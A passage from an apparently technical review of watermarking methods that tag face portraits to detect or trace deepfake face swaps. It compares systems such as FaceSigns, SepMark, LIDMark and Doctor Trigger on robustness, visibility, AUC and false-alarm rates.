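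The tag also changed the image fairly heavily by later standards. Average PSNR ranged from 32.5 to 35.2 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of four to six steps in each colour value. SSIM was between 0.93 and 0.95.

### Payload, visibility and survival

Developers want a tag to carry a long message, leave the picture looking unchanged, and survive processing. Improving one of these usually makes at least one of the others worse.

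FakeTagger recovers longer messages less reliably. Wang and colleagues kept the number of hidden bits at 150 and varied how many carried the message and how many were spare. The system recovered more than 95 percent of 20-bit messages whole, but fewer than 90 percent of 45-bit messages.

Information theory puts a limit on what any code can achieve here. *StegaStamp* (2019), which describes a system for hiding links in printed photographs, applies the standard formula for a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p. On average, each hidden bit can reliably convey at most

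C(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of message. At an error rate of 5 percent, C is about 0.71, so 150 hidden bits could convey at most 107. The formula can also be turned round to ask how many errors a message of a given length could withstand. For 20 bits of message in 150, the limit is about 29 percent. For 45 bits it is about 19 percent. Practical codes of this length fail well before that.

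Hiding more bits in total causes a different problem, because each bit gets less of the picture. Bistroń and Piotrowski describe the signal available to a bit as the strength of the pixel changes multiplied by the area they cover. In a picture 256 pixels wide, a 64-bit tag leaves 32 by 32 pixels for each bit, while a 16,384-bit tag leaves only 2 by 2. When they rotated the pictures by 10 degrees, the bit error rate was 22 percent for the short tag and 50 percent for the long one. The long tag also had a lower PSNR, at 36.1 decibels against 39.1. These figures come from a design that ties each bit to a fixed place. A system that spreads its message over the whole picture, as HiDDeN does, may degrade differently.

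A stronger tag is more visible and doesn't always reduce errors. When Bistroń and Piotrowski doubled the strength of the 64-bit tag after training, errors on otherwise untouched pictures rose from 0.01 to 1.5 percent. With the 16,384-bit tag, they rose from 0.06 to 14 percent. One reason is that pixel values cannot go below black or above white, so the software cuts off changes that would exceed those limits.

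Making a tag survive compression also reduces picture quality. In HiDDeN, training against simulated JPEG compression lowered the PSNR of the brightness channel from 44.6 decibels to about 30. Compression discards the fine detail where changes are hardest to see, so the encoder had to hide the tag elsewhere.

Larger networks can ease the trade-off. The developers of StegaStamp found that HiDDeN's accuracy dropped significantly when they trained it for 100 bits instead of 30, even with larger pictures. Bistroń and Piotrowski list more recent systems that carry up to 256 bits, and one, ChunkySeal, that carries 1,024 with about the same quality and robustness as its 256-bit predecessor. This required an encoder roughly 90 times larger and changes to all three colour channels instead of only brightness. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) lists computing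 power among the things that developers must balance against payload.

### DiffMark: redrawing the portrait with the tag

FakeTagger's encoder adds the message in a single pass. *DiffMark* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that redraws the portrait over ten passes, adding the tag at each one. This encoder is a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step and is used in many current image generators.

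An ordinary diffusion model would generate a new face. To prevent this, DiffMark gives the network a copy of Ana's portrait at every step, multiplied by √(1 − ᾱ). The value of ᾱ is close to 0 when the picture is mostly noise and approaches 1 as the noise is removed, so the portrait guides the early steps strongly and the later ones less. Sun and colleagues chose this weighting so that the network would use the picture it was generating instead of just copying the original.

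The network encodes the message using a lookup table with two entries for each position, one for a 0 and one for a 1. In a 30-bit tag, the entry number is i + 30w, where i is the position, counted from 0, and w is the bit, so a 1 in position 4 selects entry 34. Each entry is a list of numbers learned during training. At each point in the picture, the network calculates how much of each selected entry to mix in.

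The training used a frozen autoencoder called VQGAN, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it, in place of a deepfake tool, just as FakeTagger's training used the AutoGAN simulator. With 30 bits in portraits 128 pixels wide, the bit error rate was 0.01 percent after a face swap with UniFace and 5.6 percent after one with SimSwap. With 128 bits in portraits 256 pixels wide, it ranged from 0.6 to 6.0 percent across five tools, and the average was lower than for six earlier systems in the same tests. Training on the autoencoder alone also made the tag fairly resistant to JPEG compression, which surprised the developers.

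Sun and colleagues report these average error rates but not how many messages were recovered without errors, so their results are not directly comparable with FakeTagger's. If errors were independent, only about 18 percent of 30-bit messages would be intact at an error rate of 5.6 percent, and fewer than one in a thousand 128-bit messages would be intact at 6.0 percent. The true figures could be higher if errors cluster in some messages. An error-correcting code could raise them further but would use some of the payload.

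DiffMark can also make a tag easier to read after a particular deepfake tool has altered the portrait. For SimSwap, the software runs the unfinished portrait through the tool at each step of tagging, tries to read the tag from the result and adjusts the portrait to make the reading more accurate. This cut the error rate after SimSwap from 6.0 to 1.2 percent for 128-bit tags. It helped less with tools that were not used during tagging. After UniFace, for example, the error rate fell only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. The guidance also increased the time needed to tag a small portrait from 0.13 to 0.75 seconds, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for each of the earlier systems. Reading the tag is still fast, since the decoder needs only one pass.

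The trade-off between keeping the tag invisible and making it survive was as sharp as in older designs. When Sun and colleagues gave the message a low weight throughout training, PSNR reached 48 decibels, but the decoder could only guess. With a weight ten times higher, the average error rate fell to 0.9 percent and PSNR fell to 38 decibels. They chose to start with the higher weight and then lower it, which gave 41 decibels and an error rate of 1.8 percent.

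### SAiW: hiding a logo

SAiW, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2026, hides a small black-and-white logo instead of an account number. Each logo stands for a platform or an image tool, so "source" here means the maker of the file or its software, not a person in the picture. An investigator can recognise the recovered logo by eye, even if some of it is damaged.

The logo is 64 by 64 pixels. A small network condenses it into 128 numbers, which SAiW uses to calculate how much to scale and shift the encoder's internal features at ten stages. SimSwap uses a similar technique to insert a donor's identity into a base picture. The logo affects how the encoder processes the whole portrait, and the encoder produces a faint pattern that the software adds to the pixels. A map of brightness and edges makes the changes stronger in textured areas, such as hair, and weaker in smooth ones.

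The decoder has two outputs. One is a redrawn logo, and the other identifies the source or indicates that the picture has no tag. FakeTagger's decoder always returns bits, so it cannot indicate that a tag is missing.

Das and colleagues worked mainly with a collection of genuine portraits and fakes made with six tools, including SimSwap and FaceApp. PSNR averaged between 51 and 57 decibels. A PSNR of 55 decibels is equivalent to changing about one colour value in five by a single step, which is a far smaller change than FakeTagger's. The decoder recovered at least 97 percent of the logo's pixels after changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, noise and blurring.

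A decoder can reach 97 percent more easily on a logo than on the bits of an account number. Neighbouring pixels in a logo usually have the same colour, and a decoder that has seen the logo in training may need only enough signal to recognise it before drawing the rest. Account numbers have no such patterns. The logo's 4,096 pixels may therefore convey far less information than a 4,096-bit message.

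SAiW's decoder named the right source for 84 percent of pictures. It had eight possible answers: the six tools, a tagged genuine photograph and an untagged picture. Three error-free bits can distinguish eight answers, so 84 percent is a modest result for such a well-preserved logo. The result may not depend entirely on the tag, because Das and colleagues suggest that the decoder also picks up signatures of the tools themselves, which would make it partly a passive detector.

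The six tools had also finished their work before SAiW tagged the pictures. This matches the intended use, in which a company tags files as it creates them. But none of the reported tests altered a face after tagging, so it is unknown whether SAiW's logo in Ana's portrait would survive if Ben swapped the face.

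## Tags designed to break when a face is changed

FakeTagger and DiffMark use robust tags, which cannot show whether Ben changed Ana's face. A semi-fragile tag should reveal the change by breaking, but stay readable after harmless processing such as compression.

A fully fragile tag, which breaks if even one bit of the picture changes, would be simpler to make but of little use online, because platforms routinely recompress uploads.

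### How training makes a tag break

*FaceGuard* (2021) describes an early system that flags a face as fake if its tag doesn't match the expected one closely enough. The system that later studies most often use for comparison is FaceSigns, which Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022), in *FaceSigns*, trained to fail selectively. In each round of training, the software makes two altered copies of a tagged portrait, one with harmless processing and one with simulated tampering. The decoder reads both, and the message loss is

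message loss = ‖s − s_b‖₁ − ‖s − s_m‖₁

Here s is the hidden message, s_b is the reading from the harmless copy and s_m is the reading from the tampered copy. Each term adds up the differences between the message and one of the readings. Because of the minus sign, training can lower the loss by making the harmless copy's reading more accurate or the tampered copy's reading less accurate.

The harmless changes were blurring, JPEG compression, adjustments to saturation and contrast, shifts of up to 10 pixels, rotations of up to 10 degrees, and shrinking a picture then enlarging it again.

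Neekhara and colleagues simulated tampering with software that faded the tag around the eyes, nose and lips and left it intact elsewhere. They did not use real deepfake tools because the networks might have learned only the quirks of those tools. The simulation assumes that any deepfake will disturb these facial features, which is reasonable for a face swap but less so for an edit that only recolours the hair.

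The loss continues to reward wrong bits beyond the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a face change can push the error rate above that level. After swaps with one tool, FaceSwap, the decoder got 68 percent of the bits wrong. *DeepForgeSeal*, which describes a newer semi-fragile tag with a similar training goal, reports error rates of 76 to 94 percent after four face-changing tools. If every bit were wrong, exchanging the zeros and ones would restore the message. In principle, error rates well above 50 percent could help to separate tagged fakes from untagged pictures, whose error rate should be near 50 percent. But DeepForgeSeal flags everything above a single cut-off, so it doesn't use this difference.

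### What the AUC of 0.996 measures

FaceSigns hides 128 bits in a portrait 256 pixels wide, with a PSNR of 36 decibels. In tests by Neekhara and colleagues, the bit error rate was at most 1.6 percent after JPEG compression and at most 2.6 percent after three Instagram filters not used in training. The error rate was 35 percent after SimSwap and 48 percent after another neural face-swap tool.

The AUC of 0.996 measures how well the number of wrong bits separated face-swapped pictures from untouched, compressed or filtered ones. Every picture in both groups had a tag, so the figure doesn't cover untagged pictures. It also covers only a few kinds of harmless processing.

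An AUC also doesn't show how large the gap between the groups was. StegaStamp, a robust tag, had an AUC of 0.894 in the same comparison even though its decoder still read 97 to 98 percent of the bits after a swap. The decoder had read slightly more after harmless processing, and a small but consistent difference is enough for a high AUC. DeepForgeSeal retested FaceSigns with the threshold published for it, and FaceSigns classified 80 to 96 percent of pictures correctly, depending on the deepfake tool and the picture collection.

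### The argument from a broken tag

Using a semi-fragile tag to detect a fake involves a short argument:

1. Someone tagged this picture before it circulated.
2. Harmless processing leaves the tag readable.
3. The decoder cannot read the tag.
4. Therefore, someone changed the face.

*DeepForgeSeal* says outright that a broken or unreadable tag "directly signals tampering", with no need to compare the picture with a source. But the decoder's failure establishes only the third line, and the first two need separate evidence. Inferring tampering from a failed decode also depends on the assumption that everything that can happen to a picture is either harmless processing or a change to the face.

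Suppose Ana's employer posts an untagged portrait of her. The decoder still returns 128 bits, and about half of them match the expected message by chance. A tagged portrait with a swapped face can give the same result.

When few portraits have tags, a failed check can reveal almost nothing, because portraits without tags fail too. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 portraits, 1 percent of which have changed faces, and the tag breaks in 99 percent of the changed portraits and 5 percent of the others. If every portrait had a tag, 594 tags would be broken, and 99 of those portraits, or one in six, would have changed faces. If only 1,000 portraits had tags, the decoder would also find no valid tag in the other 9,000. About 9,060 portraits would then fail the check, and only 1.1 percent of them would have changed faces, almost the same as the share among all the portraits.

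When Ben takes a screenshot of Ana's portrait, his device may resize it, save it in a new format and capture part of the surrounding page. FaceSigns was trained to withstand only one kind of processing at a time, and Neekhara and colleagues did not test screenshots.

Tags seem to need specific training to survive combinations of edits. DeepForgeSeal trains its tag against a program that learns which mixtures of edits break it. The error rate after harmless processing was 1 percent with this program, 13 percent with training on random mixtures, and 28 percent with training on a single kind of edit. *ScreenMark* (2024) describes a tag made for screenshots of any content and tests it with four real screenshot tools and small random crops. It shows that a tag can survive a screenshot, but not that a semi-fragile face tag will.

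FaceSigns did well on the three Instagram filters but less well on other edits in later tests. *SepMark* (Wu, Liao and Ou, 2023) reported an error rate of 11 percent after a change in brightness and 8 percent after a change in hue. After random noise, the error rate was 7 percent in *SepMark*, 27 percent in *DeepForgeSeal* and 48 percent in *FractalForensics* (Wang, Liu and Cheng, 2025). The studies probably used different strengths of noise. At 48 percent, an unaltered face would look as suspicious as a swapped one.

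Some filters are also hard to classify as either harmless processing or a change to the face. A beauty filter that enlarges Ana's eyes technically changes her face, so a tag that breaks may be working as designed. But Ana and her followers might not call the result a deepfake.

A newspaper may crop a portrait to fit a column without altering the face. *DeepForgeSeal* reports that FaceSigns, whose training included only small shifts and rotations, got 28 percent of the bits wrong after cropping. In the same study, it got 38 to 51 percent wrong after face changes, so a carefully chosen cut-off might distinguish cropping from face changes. SepMark's developers left cropping off their list of harmless changes because they found it hard to regard as ordinary processing of a complete face.

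Knowing where the tag broke would help explain why it broke. Wang and colleagues divide the portrait into squares 32 pixels wide and hide four bits in each. If only the squares over the face are damaged, a change to the face explains the damage better than compression, which would affect the whole picture. Their system read at least 99 percent of the bits after each of five kinds of harmless processing, including noise. But damage confined to the face could also come from a sticker or a censor's blur, and an untagged picture would still give wrong bits everywhere.

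### SepMark: one tag, two decoders

SepMark addresses the problem of untagged pictures by reading the same tag with two decoders, a robust one called the Tracer and a semi-fragile one called the Detector. If the Tracer recovers a message that the Detector can't, the picture evidently had a tag and has since been altered.

Two separate tags embedded in the same image interfere with each other. When Wu and colleagues added a robust tag from one system and then a FaceSigns tag, the decoder for the robust tag misread an average of 8 percent of its bits after harmless processing. With SepMark's single tag, the Tracer decoder misread less than 0.01 percent.

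The two decoders have the same structure but are trained differently. The Tracer is trained to recover the message from every altered copy. The Detector is trained to recover it from harmless copies, but to output 0 for each bit when the face has been changed. An output of 0 is undecided because SepMark represents each bit as −0.1 or 0.1. Unlike FaceSigns, this training aims for an error rate near 50 percent and doesn't reward the decoder for inverting the message.

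There are four possible combinations of readings. In the table, a reading counts as valid if it matches a message known to be in use, such as an entry in a registry.

| Tracer | Detector | What the readings support |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Same message | The picture had this tag, and the face is probably unchanged since tagging |
| Valid | No match | The picture had this tag, and then someone changed the face or processed the picture in a way the Detector doesn't tolerate |
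| No match | No match | The picture never had a tag from this system, or the tag was lost; no conclusion about the face |
| No match | Valid | An unexpected result, perhaps a decoder error or a chance match |

With 128-bit messages in portraits 256 pixels wide, both decoders had average error rates below 0.01 percent after harmless processing. After face changes, the Tracer's average was 1.1 percent and the Detector's was 45 percent. SimSwap was the hardest case for the Tracer, which got 7.9 percent of the bits wrong, or about ten bits per message. A search for the right registry entry would therefore have to tolerate some errors. These tests used the same three deepfake tools as the training, so they don't show how SepMark handles an unfamiliar one.

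Wu and colleagues suggest that people could also detect fakes without knowing the original message, by checking whether the two decoders agree. This works less well for untagged pictures. In untagged portraits, the decoders disagreed on only 17 to 18 percent of bits after harmless processing, and on 49 to 50 percent after face changes. The decoders seem to have learned to recognise the output of these deepfake tools, as a passive detector would. That might be useful, but an untagged fake would give much the same result as a tagged one, so disagreement alone does not show that a picture ever had a tag. Someone still has to check the Tracer's message against a registry.

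The Detector can also fail when nobody has edited the picture. When Wu and colleagues used a version trained on portraits 128 pixels wide to tag portraits 512 pixels wide, the Detector got 25 percent of the bits wrong without any processing, while the Tracer made no errors. Compressing the picture first cut the Detector's error rate to 0.7 percent, perhaps because the training had included so much processing.

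Group photographs are even harder. Zhang and colleagues compared several systems with their own, DAWF, which puts a separate 15-bit tag in each face. The table gives the average error rates of the semi-fragile decoders.

| System | After harmless processing | After face swaps |
|---|---|---|
| FaceSigns | 32.7% | 36.8% |
| SepMark | 20.0% | 30.6% |
| WaveGuard | 0.007% | 0.002% |
| DAWF | 0.6% | 40.7% |

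FaceSigns barely distinguished the two groups. JPEG compression alone caused a 50 percent error rate, more than any of the four face-swap tools caused. Neekhara and colleagues had reported reading 99.5 percent of the bits in group photographs, but they do not mention compressing or filtering those pictures. By contrast, the semi-fragile tag in WaveGuard, another system with two decoders, survived the swaps, so WaveGuard would have passed the fakes as intact.

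The comparison favours DAWF, which Zhang and colleagues designed for small faces. They tested SepMark and WaveGuard on whole pictures at a width of 256 pixels, where one swapped face may disturb only a small part of the tag. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these two systems handle a single large portrait, but they show that a cut-off chosen for portraits can't simply be reused for group photographs.

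### Tags that mislead detectors

If neither decoder finds a tag, a platform may turn to a passive detector, but tags can interfere with these detectors. To study this problem, SepMark's developers and two colleagues added tags to fakes made with four tools, including SimSwap and StyleGAN (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*). This resembles what happens when a platform tags every upload without knowing which ones are fake.

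The detectors then misclassified more of the fakes as genuine. The detector Xception caught 21 percent of the untagged fakes but only 11 percent of those with FaceSigns tags. EfficientNet, another detector, caught 53 percent of the untagged fakes and 28 percent of those with SepMark tags. Accuracy on genuine pictures hardly changed. Wu and colleagues think the tags overlap with the traces that detectors use to identify fakes, and that a detector tends to classify a picture as genuine when it cannot detect those traces.

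SepMark tags modestly reduced detection on average. Across nine detectors, the share of fakes caught fell from 43 percent without tags to about 38 percent with them, while JPEG compression cut it to 22 percent.

The remedy, AdvMark, retrains the encoder and decoder of an existing tagging system to help a detector, without changing the detector. It adds a penalty whenever the detector misclassifies a tagged picture. The encoder learns to make tiny changes that lead the detector to label fakes as fake and genuine pictures as genuine, while keeping the message readable. When Wu and colleagues retrained SepMark's robust tag to help Xception, the share of tagged fakes that Xception caught rose from 15 to nearly 100 percent.

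A platform cannot know which detector other people will use, so results on unfamiliar detectors matter more. Retraining SepMark with three detectors at once raised the average across all nine to 79 percent, with little loss of picture quality. But that average includes the three used in training, and one unfamiliar detector still caught only 30 percent of the fakes. Retraining MBRS, another robust tag, made some detectors worse. One detector that had caught 60 percent of the untagged fakes caught only 2 percent after Wu and colleagues retrained the tag to help Xception. That version also lowered the PSNR from 44 to 39 decibels.

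AdvMark's tag might help a fake pass as genuine if someone changes the face after tagging. The encoder would push Ana's genuine portrait towards a "genuine" verdict, and some of that effect might remain after Ben swaps her face. Wu and colleagues tested pictures that were already genuine or fake when the encoder tagged them, so their results don't rule this out.

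## Tags that describe the face they are placed in

Unlike a broken semi-fragile tag, a robust tag could indicate what a face looked like before it was changed, if the tag contained a short description of the face instead of an account number. Suppose Ana's portrait has such a tag, and Ben swaps in someone else's face. The tag survives the swap, so a decoder can recover the description of Ana's face, and other software can describe the face now visible. If the two descriptions differ by more than harmless processing would explain, someone has probably changed the face since tagging.

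This check needs neither the original portrait nor a list of hidden messages. If Ana's sister reposts the portrait unchanged, the description still fits the face, so the check avoids the false alarm that a tag containing an account number would cause.

A mismatch between the tag's description and the software's description of the visible face is evidence of a change only if the picture was tagged, the decoder read the tag correctly, and the software described the face correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the descriptions will differ even if the face is unchanged. The check can detect changes only in what the tag describes, such as the person's identity or the shape of the face.

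### A tag made from the person's identity

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Identity Perceptual Watermark Against Deepfake Face Swapping*, derive the tag from the same kind of identity vector that face-swap tools use. Their software makes and hides it in five steps:

1. A face-recognition network turns the portrait into an identity vector.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, shortens the vector to 64 or 128 numbers while keeping as much as possible of the variation between people.
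3. The software rescales these numbers to between 0 and 1, then rounds each to a bit, using 0.5 as the cut-off.
4. It encrypts the bits.
5. An encoder hides the encrypted bits in the portrait.

The encryption is meant to stop an attacker from writing a new tag that fits the swapped face. Its key comes from a sequence in which each number determines the next:

xᵢ₊₁ = 3.93 xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), with x₀ = 0.1.

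The sequence has no visible pattern. The software multiplies each number by 5¹¹ and drops the fraction. The key bit is 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. The software then flips each bit of the tag where the key has a 1, so 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores the original. Because the constants are fixed, every picture has the same key, and anyone with both the plain and encrypted forms of one tag could work it out. Wang and colleagues suggest starting from a random point in the sequence for extra protection.

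To check a suspect picture, the software repeats the first four steps on the visible face and counts how many bits of the result match the hidden tag. Encryption doesn't affect the count, because it flips bits at the same positions in both.

Wang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder first on harmless edits and then on one face-swap tool, SimSwap. The tagged portraits had a PSNR of about 45 decibels. They then tested the system against eight tools, seven of which it had not seen in training. The first two columns of results are for portraits 256 pixels wide.

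| Face-swap tool | Bits read correctly | AUC for detecting the swap | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | 99.98% | 0.982 | 99.89% |
| InfoSwap | 99.73% | 0.995 | 99.92% |
| UniFace | 94.86% | 0.990 | 98.72% |
| E4S | 93.33% | 0.987 | 98.08% |
| DiffSwap | 93.43% | 0.981 | 99.31% |
| FuseAnyPart | 98.53% | 0.983 | 99.87% |
| Face-Adapter | 87.23% | 0.992 | 77.36% |
| REFace | 94.83% | 0.859 | 99.33% |

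The AUC was 0.976 on a mixture of all eight tools. Four passive detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.75. Three were also trained only on SimSwap fakes, while the fourth, SBIs, generated its own training fakes.

The last column gives the tracing results. Wang and colleagues compared each recovered tag with the people in their collection and counted how often the person in the base picture ranked first. The average was 96.56 percent, or 99.3 percent excluding Face-Adapter. The "source" here is the person whose face the swap removed. The tag doesn't identify a particular file or account, since other portraits of Ana should have similar tags.

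The two weakest results have opposite causes. After Face-Adapter, the decoder misread 13 percent of the bits. This made it harder to find the right person but did not hurt detection, because misread bits also add to the mismatch, so a high AUC doesn't show that the decoder recovered the old description accurately. After REFace, the decoder read the tag well, but the mismatch was often small. Wang and colleagues suspect that REFace leaves too much of the original person's identity in the new face.

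After a SimSwap face swap, the decoder read almost every bit correctly, but the AUC was only 0.982. Most of the remaining errors probably come from describing the visible face rather than from decoding the tag, since noise or blurring in a genuine picture can change the identity vector enough to flip some bits.

Wang and colleagues also report that SepMark's robust tag ranked the right person first in only 10 percent of cases. This comparison is hard to interpret because the test probably lacked a suitable list for SepMark to search. After FuseAnyPart, SepMark's decoder read 98 percent of the bits correctly, but the search found the right person in only 0.3 percent of cases. Searching a registry of SepMark's messages should have worked far better.

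### Telling an untagged picture from a fake

An untagged portrait of Ana would look like a fake, because the bits the decoder returned would not describe her face. The AUCs above don't cover untagged pictures.

*Towards Generalized Proactive Defense against Face Swapping with Contour-Hybrid Watermark* describes CMark, a system that uses a 32-bit tag. Half of the tag describes the texture around the face, including the hair and ears, and the other half describes the person's identity. A face swap changes the texture much less than the identity, so CMark first uses the texture bits to check whether a tag is present. If more than three of the 16 texture bits do not match the visible picture, CMark treats the picture as untagged. Otherwise, it reports a fake if more than three of the identity bits do not match.

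CMark's developers trained it without any face-swap tool. It averaged 94 percent accuracy across eight tools on portraits 256 pixels wide, but only 84 percent for DiffSwap. The developers counted a tagged picture as an error if it failed the texture check.

Sixteen bits give only a rough description of a person. If strangers' bits agreed purely by chance, about one pair in 94 would differ in three bits or fewer, and CMark would accept a swap between them as genuine. People who look alike would probably pass more often.

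### LIDMark: the positions of 68 points

LIDMark, which Wu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, describes the shape of the face instead of the person's identity. It adapts a check from LampMark, a 2024 system by several of the researchers who developed the identity tag. Both systems derive their tags from facial landmarks, which are standard points on the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth.

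LIDMark uses 68 landmarks. Each has a horizontal and a vertical position, which the software divides by the picture's width and height to get 136 numbers between 0 and 1. LIDMark also adds a 16-bit identifier, which Wu and colleagues computed from the picture's file name in their experiments. The decoder estimates the landmark positions and reads the identifier through separate outputs.

Landmark software then finds the same 68 points on the face now visible. The check averages the distance between the two sets:

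D = (1/68) Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

Here pᵢ is a landmark's position according to the tag, and qᵢ is its position in the suspect picture. If D is more than 3.2375 pixels, LIDMark classifies the face as fake. Wu and colleagues chose this threshold to maximise the share of fakes caught minus the share of genuine faces wrongly flagged.

The threshold may leave very little room for error. In portraits 256 pixels wide, the positions the decoder recovered were off by an average of 2.96 pixels in unaltered pictures and 3.39 pixels after JPEG compression. Even if the landmark software made no mistakes, a typical compressed portrait would fail the check. In portraits 128 pixels wide, the average error after harmless processing was only 1.2 pixels. Wu and colleagues give a single threshold and don't say which size it is for. A version with a 32-bit identifier was more accurate at the larger size, with an average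 error of 2.2 pixels.

LIDMark locates a change by calculating the average distance separately for each part of the face and applying the same threshold. If only the mouth exceeds it, the software marks the mouth as altered. Wu and colleagues show examples but don't report how often the marked part is correct. I expect more errors than for the whole face, because an eyebrow has only five landmarks and an eye six, so a few badly placed points can change the average a lot.

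Lee and colleagues retrained LIDMark on three video collections and tested it on SimSwap fakes. The AUC was 1.00 on one collection, 0.84 on another and 0.74 on the third. The AUC was also 1.00 for StarGAN-v2, an attribute editor, but the average landmark distance in those fakes was 240 trillion pixels, so the decoder had evidently failed to recover the old face at all. The average distance in harmless copies was 13.1 pixels, four times Wu and colleagues' threshold. Anyone using LIDMark on a new kind of picture would probably need to reset the threshold.

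### What an AUC of 0.9388 means in practice

LIDMark's check has an AUC of 0.9388, but this doesn't show how many pictures fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and Wu and colleagues don't report that number.

A rough estimate is possible if the distances in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.9388 gives a d of about 2.19. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the error rate in each group is Φ(−d/2), or about 14 percent. The check would miss one fake in seven and flag one genuine face in seven. By the same calculation, the identity tag's AUC of 0.976 corresponds to error rates of about 8 percent.

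Suppose a platform checks 10,000 tagged portraits, of which 100 have changed faces. LIDMark would catch about 86 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,360 genuine portraits, so only 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold that flagged 1 percent of genuine portraits would cut the false alarms to 99 but catch only about 44 fakes. These numbers are only a guide, because they assume that the distances follow bell curves, which may not be true. They suggest that a mismatch should lead to a closer look at the picture, not automatic removal.

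### Photographs with several faces

LIDMark's tag describes one face, so it is unsuitable for group photographs. Faces in such photographs are also small. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues used to develop DAWF, released in April 2026, the average face was about 62 pixels wide.

DAWF finds each face, resizes it to 64 by 64 pixels, hides a separate 15-bit message in it and puts the face back. Fifteen bits leave little room to describe the face, so the message is an arbitrary number. Like SepMark, DAWF detects changes with a robust decoder and a semi-fragile one. The semi-fragile decoder learns to fail only on altered faces, so swapping one face should leave the tags in neighbouring faces readable. If the cut-off were 10 percent wrong bits, two wrong bits out of 15 would mark a face as changed.

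The average AUC across four face-swap tools was 0.91. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged faces that were fake with the share of fake faces that the software flagged, was 0.87 out of 1. SimSwap's fakes were the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.87 and an F1 score of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues left out faces of 20 pixels or less, which are common in pictures of crowds.

A longer message made the system less reliable. With 30 bits per face, the F1 score fell to 0.81, and the robust decoder's error rate after swaps rose from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. Processing each face at 128 by 128 pixels recovered most of the lost decoding accuracy but only some of the lost F1 score. This suggests that fitting something like LIDMark's 136 landmark coordinates into every face in a crowd would be difficult.

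### Doctor Trigger: keeping the description with the publisher

Doctor Trigger, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, saves space another way, by storing the description in the publisher's private record instead of in the picture. The picture contains only the faint keyed signal that links it to the published version.

The record includes the phase of each wave that makes up the face, or roughly where its crests lie, which helps determine where edges appear in the picture. To compare a circulating copy with the record, the software calculates

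C = Σ wₖ cos(φₖ − tₖ) / Σ wₖ

Here φₖ is the phase of wave k in the copy, tₖ is the recorded phase, and the weight wₖ is larger for waves that were strong in the original. Identical phases give a score of 1. In a test with 24 published faces, copies scored an average of 0.997 against the right record and 0.10 against the wrong ones. The highest score against a wrong record was 0.43.

A second score measures the keyed signal, and the publisher needs both scores. Lee and colleagues tested 400 unpublished originals. The phase comparison, with a threshold loose enough to allow for JPEG compression, accepted all of them because they look almost the same as the published versions. The keyed-signal test rejected all 400 and accepted 99.5 percent of compressed published copies. But the keyed signal can survive a face swap, so it can't replace the phase comparison.

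There are three possible answers:

- **Confirmed** means that both scores are high enough.
- **Unconfirmed** means that at least one score is too low.
- **Unavailable** means that the software cannot make a valid comparison. It may not have the right record, may be unable to align the face, or may have no suitable threshold for the processing the copy has gone through.

The third answer is useful because it separates a missing record from a mismatch. But an unconfirmed image is not necessarily fake, since a genuine portrait of Ana will also come back unconfirmed if someone checks it against the record of a different portrait. Lee and colleagues therefore want people to review these cases. They evaluated this human review, but a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing the results.

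The phase comparison had an AUC of at least 0.99 on clean SimSwap fakes from three video collections. Lee and colleagues then processed 200 published faces, and manipulated versions of them, in several ways. For each kind of processing, they set the threshold to reject about 1 percent of harmless copies. The table shows the results of the phase comparison alone.

| Processing | Face swaps rejected | Reenactments rejected |
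|---|---|---|
| Simulated screenshot | 100% | 100% |
| One social media repost | 98.5% | 100% |
| Two reposts | 63% | 100% |
| Video compression, single frame | 11% | 99.5% |
| Cropping to the central 90 percent | 6% | 99% |

Averaging the score over a whole clip raised the share of swaps rejected after video compression from 11 to 65 percent. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because the processing has removed much of the difference between swapped and genuine faces. A publisher would do better to answer "unavailable" for cropped copies than to confirm them with a test that misses 94 percent of swaps.

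In the tests, Lee and colleagues also gave the software details that a newsroom may not know, such as how each copy had been processed and where the original crop lay. The screenshot and both kinds of repost removed the file's link to its record, so in practice someone would have to find the right record another way.

### Changes that the comparison can miss

If Ben keeps Ana's face but makes her appear to shout, the identity tag still matches because the picture still shows Ana. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect this kind of reenactment.

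LIDMark might detect a reenactment, since the mouth has moved, but Wu and colleagues did not test it on any. The mouth accounts for 20 of the 68 landmarks. If the decoder made no errors and only the mouth changed, those 20 points would have to move by an average of 11 pixels for the whole-face distance to exceed the threshold. A separate check of the mouth would be more sensitive, but LIDMark checks the parts of a face only after it has classified the whole picture as fake. Doctor Trigger's phase comparison did well on reenactments, as the table shows.

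A face swap that preserves the shape of the face causes the reverse problem. The identity changes, but the landmarks may hardly move, because swap tools are designed to copy the pose and expression of the base picture. CMark's developers measured points along the outline of the face before and after swaps with one tool, in pictures 256 pixels wide, and most differed by less than five pixels. An identity tag is better suited to this case. Wang and colleagues plan to add facial features to their tag so that it can detect both swaps and reenactments.

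Lookalikes are difficult for an identity tag because the descriptions of the old and new faces may be almost the same. Wang and colleagues found no two people with identical tags among the 6,217 in one collection or the 5,749 in another. But the check has to tolerate some wrong bits, so similar tags matter too, and Wang and colleagues did not test lookalikes or twins. The closest evidence is the REFace result, which suggests that detection gets worse as the new face more closely resembles the old one.

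Ben could also replace Ana's face with one from another photograph of her, perhaps to make her look drunk or frightened. The identity tag should still match, but Doctor Trigger is more likely to detect the change because it compares the copy with one published picture, not with Ana's general appearance.

A match shows at most that the described features have stayed the same since the image was tagged. If someone makes a fake from an untagged photograph and a platform then tags the fake, the tag will describe the fake face, and every later check will find a match.

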